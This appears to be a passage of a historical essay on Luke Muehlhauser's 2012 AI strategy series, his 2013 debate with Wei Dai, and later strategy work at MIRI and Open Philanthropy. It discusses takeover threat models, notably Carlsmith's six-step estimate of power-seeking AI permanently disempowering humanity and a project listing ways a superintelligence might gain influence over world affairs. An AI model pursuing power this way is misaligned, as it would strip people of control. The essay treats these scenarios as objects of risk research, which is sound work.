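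He also hoped that mathematics would attract exceptionally able people who would later turn to strategy. One example was Paul Christiano, who became interested through a puzzle about using cryptography to confine an AI, then spent more than 200 hours talking to Shulman and became one of the strategists Muehlhauser most valued. In 2012 Muehlhauser had told Wei Dai that when SI asked for strategists directly, people offered their services after a month's thought and less than 100 pages of reading, and the staff wasted time trying to guide them. He said SI couldn't tell whether someone would be useful until they had read 500 pages and talked regularly with SI or FHI for months. Mathematicians could show that they were useful much sooner.

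These arguments did not convince Wei Dai. He pointed out that mathematics being easier to promote was a reason to prefer it only if promoting it did a similar amount of good. He also repeated his 2012 worry that public research would be hard to stop, and asked what MIRI would do if it came to regret starting it. When he asked what MIRI's workshops had so far taught it about strategy, Muehlhauser answered "Very little", because they had not been running for long.

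The decision to put mathematics first came about nine months after the tree post, so it cannot be why the series stopped in April 2012. But it is a good explanation of why nobody at MIRI resumed it. Muehlhauser also had a new argument against resuming it, because he now expected the technical work to answer some of the questions on his list.

### The exchange with Wei Dai

In September 2013 Muehlhauser and Wei Dai argued at length on LessWrong about why so little strategic thinking was public. Wei Dai had complained that MIRI made almost no effort to interest people in strategy. Muehlhauser objected that he had begun the strategy series, that he published strategic analyses and interviews on MIRI's blog, and that MIRI had paid Shulman's salary for years. Wei Dai conceded that he had missed the blog because he followed LessWrong more closely, and asked why Muehlhauser did not post there too,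 where more people would comment.

Muehlhauser replied that new strategic insights took a lot of work to find. He thought Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a few others had found most of the easy ones over the previous 15 years but had not written them up. Wei Dai found this hard to reconcile with his own experience, because he wrote down his strategic thoughts fairly easily and readers liked them. He asked why insiders had not published the same ideas if they had already had them all.

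Muehlhauser thought they had mostly had the same ideas. In MIRI's strategy meetings, the staff soon began discussing arguments that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for at least five years but that, as far as he knew, nobody had written down. There was a lot to write, other projects often seemed more valuable, and some people did not want to put their names to half-finished reasoning. When Wei Dai called the situation crazy, Muehlhauser agreed. He had been trying to get the material written since he arrived in April 2011.

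Wei Dai then quoted MIRI's April statement that further expository work was not clearly of high value, which seemed inconsistent with this. Muehlhauser explained that he had meant the very basic material, which at least 20 people could write, some of them cheaply. He added the words "of the kind we can easily purchase" to the April post to make this clear.

The harder kind of exposition was writing up analysis that a few people had done but not published, and Muehlhauser said he had tried to buy it "many many times". Paying Yudkowsky and Shulman more would not make them write faster. Paying other people to interview them and write up notes had mostly failed. It worked when Muehlhauser wrote the notes himself, "but I was busy running the organization". He thought some people could write up the analysis after an hour's conversation, but they were rare and already had other valuable work. Yudkowsky's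 time also had other uses, such as writing his Harry Potter fan fiction, which had become the most common answer when Muehlhauser asked useful newcomers how they had found MIRI.

This is the best-supported explanation, although Muehlhauser was talking about strategic writing in general. It comes from him, and it fits what happened in 2012. His assistants had done most of the work on the two historical posts, and the series stopped soon afterwards, when it reached analysis that he could not easily delegate. The explanation is harder to reconcile with his wish in July 2012 for money to hire a researcher, since he later said that money had not helped. He may have learned this after July, or he may have had in mind one of the few people who could have done the job.

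Wei Dai thought Muehlhauser was asking too much of new writers. He argued that public strategic research was not hard to buy, because new writers only had to catch up with what was already public, and that MIRI was wrongly discouraging them by saying they must first match what insiders knew. He thought knowledge that stayed in Yudkowsky's and Shulman's heads did little to build a research community, and he doubted that it was even a good guide for MIRI, since no outsider could check it. If years of effort had failed to get it written down, he saw that as another reason to encourage other people to start.

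Muehlhauser answered that he had found it hard to buy exposition, whereas the April post had used "strategic research" to mean new analysis. MIRI later admitted that the distinction was fuzzy and that most of its writings were partly both. Even a clear distinction wouldn't answer Wei Dai's main point, because a newcomer who rediscovers an insider's argument still gives everyone else something to check. Another participant similarly suggested that writing that got only 5% of the way to what the insiders knew could be worthwhile if it led more people to examine the ideas. Muehlhauser said that he did not want to discourage anyone and that enough was already public for capable people to contribute.

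### The "quick and dirty" post

Muehlhauser then suggested that he could produce more if he lowered his standards. He thought a rough sketch of his ideas would take much less time than a well-organised analysis with references, and might be enough to start a useful debate on LessWrong. He promised to try this within days by posting his "quick and dirty" thoughts on one strategic issue, and published *Intelligence Amplification and Friendly AI* on 27 September 2013.

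The post had five numbered considerations and very few references. It also listed what a person who wanted Friendly AI might work on. One option was strategic research, which Muehlhauser described as what FHI did and part of what MIRI did. He had shown a draft to Wei Dai, Shulman and Yudkowsky, and warned that others at MIRI disagreed with parts of it.

The post drew 26 comments and 21 points, almost the same score as the probability tree. Some readers engaged with the question. One proposed that MIRI and CFAR pay for their employees to use intelligence-enhancing reproductive technologies once these existed, so that more people who cared about Friendly AI would raise gifted children. Another thought general AI was only a decade away if developers put in the resources. He refused to donate to MIRI because he believed it was solving the wrong problem, but he was glad to see the discussion in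 public. He suggested building an AI whose only goal was to make people more intelligent, and penalising it whenever it became cleverer than they were.

Readers also criticized the weakest reference, the study that did not support Muehlhauser's claim about atheism and IQ. He explained that the draft had opened with a long warning that the analysis was rough, but he had cut it after feedback. He said that explaining all his reasons for the claim would have taken many hours, so he had given some of the evidence instead of none. He was plainly irritated that a reader had objected to one of the few claims he had given evidence for.

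A later comment in the September thread reads "The experiment seems to have failed." The next commenter thanked the writer for trying, so the writer was almost certainly Muehlhauser. He did not say what he counted as failure. It can hardly have been a lack of comments, since Wei Dai had cited a post with 11 comments as a success. More likely he was disappointed with the quality of the debate, or found that lower standards meant spending time defending what he had written. The commenter who thanked him also said the post had been useful to them.

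The rough post may not have been quick to write either. MIRI classed it among its short analyses for 2013, which typically took 5 to 25 person-hours each, while an interview with an expert took only a few. Muehlhauser concluded in the same review that MIRI should interview more experts, write up more of what it already knew, and describe open questions for other people to study instead of running large strategic projects itself. The list of options in the 2013 post ends with "More in later posts", but he added no more to the series.

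## How does it compare with later strategy work at MIRI and Open Philanthropy?

Muehlhauser kept working on strategy after the series stopped, first at MIRI and then at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of Karnofsky's GiveWell. He moved there in 2015, according to Coefficient Giving's profile *Luke Muehlhauser*. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

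| | 2012 series | MIRI since 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should act | A small community, perhaps through its own Friendly AI team | Governments, by agreeing to halt AI development | Funders, researchers, AI companies and governments |
| Questions | 25, mostly one sentence each | Sorted by how governments might respond to AI | Fewer, most of them tied to a decision about money or people |
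| Probabilities | Invented to illustrate a method | Scenarios compared in words | Best guesses with reasons |
| Governments and companies | A small part of the list | The main subject | A growing part of the work |
| Finished? | No | Questions left open for other researchers | Several long reports finished, many questions still open |

### Who would build a safe AI?

On 27 October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed MIRI's plans with Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt (then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford) and Dario Amodei (then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic). In Open Philanthropy's copy of the transcript, Yudkowsky says that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He did not insist that the work happen at MIRI, but he had little hope of handing safety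 results to an unrelated AI project thirty years later. Its builders would need to have cared about safety from the start, and far more than any AI project did in 2013.

Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should mainly prepare to build its own Friendly AI or produce research that anyone could use. The answer depended partly on how early in the design process developers must address safety. Muehlhauser expected the quickest route to general AI to be a jumble of machine learning and narrower programs, and thought a safe system would need a very different architecture. Steinhardt argued that the more technical safety work researchers do, the later developers can add the results to a system. He thought building safety in from the start takes the least technical work but the most persuasion. If he was right, publishing research for others to use was more promising than Yudkowsky thought.

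Yudkowsky worried most about AI systems that rewrite themselves. A policy might work 10,000 times in simulation and then fail in the real world, because real conditions differ from simulated ones. In a system that edits its own code, one such failure could permanently change the system's goals. Steinhardt replied that statistical methods can be very robust, and doubted that the logical approach MIRI favoured would scale to human-level AI.

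MIRI's (2014) summary of the meeting lists twelve disagreements, none of which mentions governments. Karnofsky expected that many of the hardest problems would be best left until advanced tool AI could help people solve them, while Yudkowsky feared there would be no time left by then. Steinhardt and Amodei found an Oracle relatively plausible, but Yudkowsky thought one would be very hard to build. Armstrong, Nesov and Wei Dai had argued about much the same things under the introductory post eighteen months earlier, so people had not moved closer to agreement.

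Muehlhauser was less committed than Yudkowsky to having MIRI build a superhuman AI. Earlier in 2013 the two had compromised on a new mission statement, under which MIRI would build one only "as necessary", and Muehlhauser hoped it would not be necessary.

MIRI then moved away from the original plan in stages. By 2017 it wanted some sufficiently careful project to build a limited AI, just capable enough to end the period in which AI could cause extinction. In 2018 it stopped publishing most new results by default, partly because they might also help people build more capable AI, a risk Wei Dai had warned of in 2012. In 2020 MIRI's leaders reported that the research they had started in 2017 had made limited progress and that they were looking for a new plan.

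MIRI settled on a strategy in 2023 and explained it in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. It would try to persuade the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Policy and public communication would probably take priority over research, because MIRI had become more pessimistic that technical work could succeed in time. One reader welcomed the change but wondered whether staff MIRI had probably hired for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving the problem could do such different work. Stabilising the world to buy time, one of 25 questions on Muehlhauser's 2012 list, had become MIRI's main objective.

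In 2025 Wei Dai argued on LessWrong that MIRI's plan around 2013, to build a Friendly AI powerful enough to transform the world, was bad even given what people knew then. He said a small team might solve every safety problem it could identify and still fail because of one it could not recognize. This argument develops the doubts about such a team's confidence that he had raised with Muehlhauser in 2012.

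Participants in the discussion disagreed about how long MIRI had held the plan. One thought it dated from around 2004 and remembered more limited aims when he joined the field. Another placed the change around 2016, without much confidence. The 2013 transcript supports Wei Dai on the main point, since Yudkowsky plainly wanted MIRI, or a project much like it, to carry out the plan. But MIRI gave up the plan because the technical work was going too slowly, whereas Wei Dai's objection would apply even if the work had gone well.

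### From questions to research projects

In May 2014, while still running MIRI, Muehlhauser was compiling another list, which would contain short proposals for several hundred PhD theses or long papers that would help clarify how to get a good outcome from advanced AI. The fields ranged from computer science to history. He planned to write up a few proposals in three to five pages each and describe the rest in two sentences until a promising researcher asked for more.

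Many of the proposals turn a question from 2012 into something a researcher could look up or measure. Muehlhauser had asked in 2012 how to deal with governments, and in 2014 he asked which software projects governments monitor and whether they ever take them over. He suggested studying the speed of takeoff by looking for cases in which a narrow AI program had improved itself rapidly, and by asking whether computational complexity theory limits how fast this can happen. For forecasting, he wanted larger surveys of experts and figures for the size of the AI field in each past decade.

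In *Project guide*, Katja Grace and Muehlhauser described the preparation for one of these projects, which was to list concrete ways in which an AI that outperforms people at every kind of intellectual work might gain influence over world affairs. They named the background a researcher would need, earlier work to read, journals that might publish the result and someone to consult (Bostrom). They also told the researcher to check that no idea was dangerous to publish, for example because it was destructive, not obvious and feasible without a superintelligence. This gave a usable rule for one project, whereas in 2012 Muehlhauser had asked in general which problems were safe to discuss.

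The new list was also far larger. Muehlhauser guessed that each modest update on a strategic question would take ten theses, so one update on each of the 25 questions from 2012 would take 250. MIRI had nowhere near the resources for that, and he was now writing for researchers elsewhere.

Some later strategy work used Muehlhauser's list of strategic projects. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to start, pointed to it in its *List of multipolar research projects*, which came out of a January 2015 workshop on futures with many powerful AIs instead of one. The workshop's participants suggested asking how forecasts should change depending on whether the military, industry or universities developed AI, which Muehlhauser had left vague in 2012. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research, thanked him for the list in its guide for grant applicants, the *Research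 survey*, which survives in Open Philanthropy's copy.

These uses of the 2014 list are documented, but there is much less evidence that the 2012 series influenced later research. The clearest case is a proposal for a study of intelligence and rationality, based on the psychologist Keith Stanovich's model of the mind. The proposal cites the series' sixth post as its motivation. The 2012 and 2014 lists overlap because Muehlhauser wrote both, but the overlap does not show that anyone else worked from the first.

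Karnofsky published his own list of eleven questions in 2022, with a *detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century* as an appendix. The questions cover the difficulty of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), strategy and takeoff. Several resemble Muehlhauser's, including how hard the technical problem is and how fast takeoff will be. For nearly all of them, he explains what people could do with an answer, how he would begin and who is already working on it. He often knew of fewer than ten people working on a question.

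For Karnofsky, the difficulty of alignment decides between nearly opposite uses of money. Most ways of putting advanced AI "in the right hands" also risk speeding it up and making a race worse, while most ways of encouraging caution make it more likely that somebody less careful gets there first. If there were good arguments that alignment is very hard, he would spend heavily on spreading them and on getting developers to cooperate, but if there were good arguments that it is not, he would help the countries, companies or people who seemed likely to make wise decisions to move faster. In 2012 Muehlhauser had asked how hard Friendly AI was and where donors could do the most good, but he did not connect the two questions.

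Ten years after Muehlhauser's appeal to careful reasoning, there were AI systems to test, but people did not agree on what a test would prove. Karnofsky also asked which experiments would change people's minds about how hard the problem was. He was bothered that he could not easily describe even an imaginary result that would make him confident an AI system was safe. He suggested proposing a naive experiment, writing down everything wrong with it and trying again.

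### From posts to long reports

At Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser worked on what it calls worldview investigations. In 2022 advice for researchers, he described one as a fairly thorough report that gives a tentative best guess, usually a number, at the answer to a large question that affects strategy, such as when people will build transformative AI (AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did). A narrower report also counts if it should noticeably change the answer to such a question. One such report, on animal welfare, helped Open Philanthropy decide to fund work on behalf of fish.

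Open Philanthropy's reports on AI timelines total about 355,000 words, and Muehlhauser's own report on consciousness is about 145,000. He had come to think that a single paper or post of under 100 pages usually adds little to strategic understanding. He learned more from unusually detailed efforts, which often took one to five years of full-time work. At the rate he once estimated for MIRI's in-depth posts, all 25 questions would have taken less than one year of full-time work (about 2,000 hours).

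By 2022 he had also become more willing to use made-up numbers. He advised tackling the important question directly, reaching a numerical answer "even though it's unjustified in many ways", and revising it later. He still recommended explaining how confident one is in each claim and why.

A reader found it odd to claim that short papers cannot be persuasive or solid enough to build on, since science normally advances through many small contributions. Muehlhauser had praised a series of papers by Saif Khan on the computer chip supply chain. After five papers, he could not tell whether Khan was making real strategic progress, but after about eight, two years in, he could see a well-supported case for particular policies. The reader pointed out that Khan had published each paper as he went, which let others criticise them.

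Muehlhauser agreed that progress can be incremental, but said it almost never works when different authors build on one another's short papers, because too much of the understanding stays in the first author's head. Khan's case supports both views, since he published in stages but carried what he had learned from each paper to the next. If Muehlhauser is right, his 2012 approach had little chance of working, because he had hoped that LessWrong readers would each contribute something on a few easy questions.

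He still saw the lack of strategic clarity as a major obstacle to reducing AI risk. Even people with similar values disagreed widely about timelines, takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, so it was very hard to tell whether an intermediate goal would reduce or increase the risk. He had started the series ten years earlier to answer much the same question.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best comparison with the 2012 probability tree is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, a worldview investigation of about 27,000 words that he first shared in 2021. Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways people did not intend. He broke this into six steps, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The figures below are from *AI Probability Trees*, a reader's summary of the report, except for the running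 product in the last column, which is added here.

| Step | Estimate | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that would not seek power harmfully is much harder than building ones that would, but are still attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
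| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Muehlhauser's tree divided the future by which of five events would come first, so giving more probability to unfriendly AI meant taking some from the other four. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each condition for a single outcome and multiplies them, so he could raise one estimate without lowering the others. If the third estimate were 80% instead of 40%, the total would double to about 10%.

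Carlsmith's steps can also be drawn as a tree. At each step the future either continues towards catastrophe or leaves that path, which gives seven possible endings whose probabilities add up to 100%. For example, Carlsmith's estimates give a 35% chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070, a 13% chance that people can but lack strong incentives to, and a 31% chance that safe systems are not much harder to build. The model stays small because only the path towards catastrophe divides further, whereas Muehlhauser would have had to extend nearly every branch of his tree before he could say how good the outcome was.

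However, Carlsmith's model gives much less guidance on what to do. It estimates the probability of one danger and assigns no value to other outcomes, so it cannot show whether a $30 billion push for emulation would be worth the money. It also stops at 2070, though people might still build such systems later. For the same reasons, his 5% does not contradict the invented 52% for unfriendly AI in the 2012 tree, which had no deadline.

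Carlsmith's numbers are still personal judgements. He based the first mainly on his own forecast of AI progress, and admitted he had not thought much about the last. But he gave reasons that people can dispute one at a time. For instance, he left a 35% chance that the trillion-dollar damage would not happen, partly because he expected smaller accidents to warn people beforehand. The summary's writer was more hopeful at this step, because competing AI systems might find it safer to trade with people than to attack them.

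Multiplying a chain of estimates can also understate the total risk if a catastrophe could happen without every step. Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two to allow for this. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, and according to the summary, he no longer fully endorses the original figures.

Carlsmith's method is closer to the FHI estimate that Armstrong recalled in 2012 than to Muehlhauser's tree. There is no sign that Carlsmith took it from either, and the resemblance isn't evidence of influence because multiplying conditional probabilities is a standard technique.

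### Governments

In 2012 governments appeared on Muehlhauser's list mainly as possible entrants in an arms race and as outsiders whom safety researchers would have to deal with. By 2025 they were central to MIRI's research. That May, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of its technical governance team published an agenda built around four ways the world might respond to advanced AI:

- Countries build the legal and technical means to restrict dangerous AI development, and later agree to halt it.
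- The United States runs a national project to build advanced AI first and control its development elsewhere.
- Governments continue to regulate lightly.
- Countries hold one another back through sabotage and the threat of it.

Barnett and Scher favoured the first scenario and thought the other three carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Unlike Muehlhauser, who did not sort his research questions, they grouped theirs by scenario, so a reader can see when each answer would matter.

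The arms race, relations with governments and the problem of buying time all remain from the 2012 series. None of the four scenarios depends on a small Friendly AI team, so there is no longer any need to ask how to recruit its members or make sure that they are altruistic. The second scenario raises a similar worry about a government, which would hold far more power than SI ever could. The main addition is deterrence between states. The topics shared with the 2012 series probably come from the subject itself, since anyone planning for a race to build AI has to ask how to slow it down.

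Muehlhauser's own work moved in the same direction, though he did not call for a halt. In April 2023 he published twelve tentative ideas for US policy. He suggested that the government track advanced chips, license the development of the most powerful models, require security measures and outside tests, and be able to shut down large computing clusters quickly. He had once expected companies to resist such limits. He also proposed an exemption from competition law so that AI companies could work together on safety.

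Muehlhauser went on to lead Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, including US policy. In July 2026, Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, took over US AI policy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Muehlhauser, who had helped recruit him, renamed his own team "AI Governance & International Policy". His team may still make some US grants, but Coefficient Giving hopes that Watney will eventually handle all of them.
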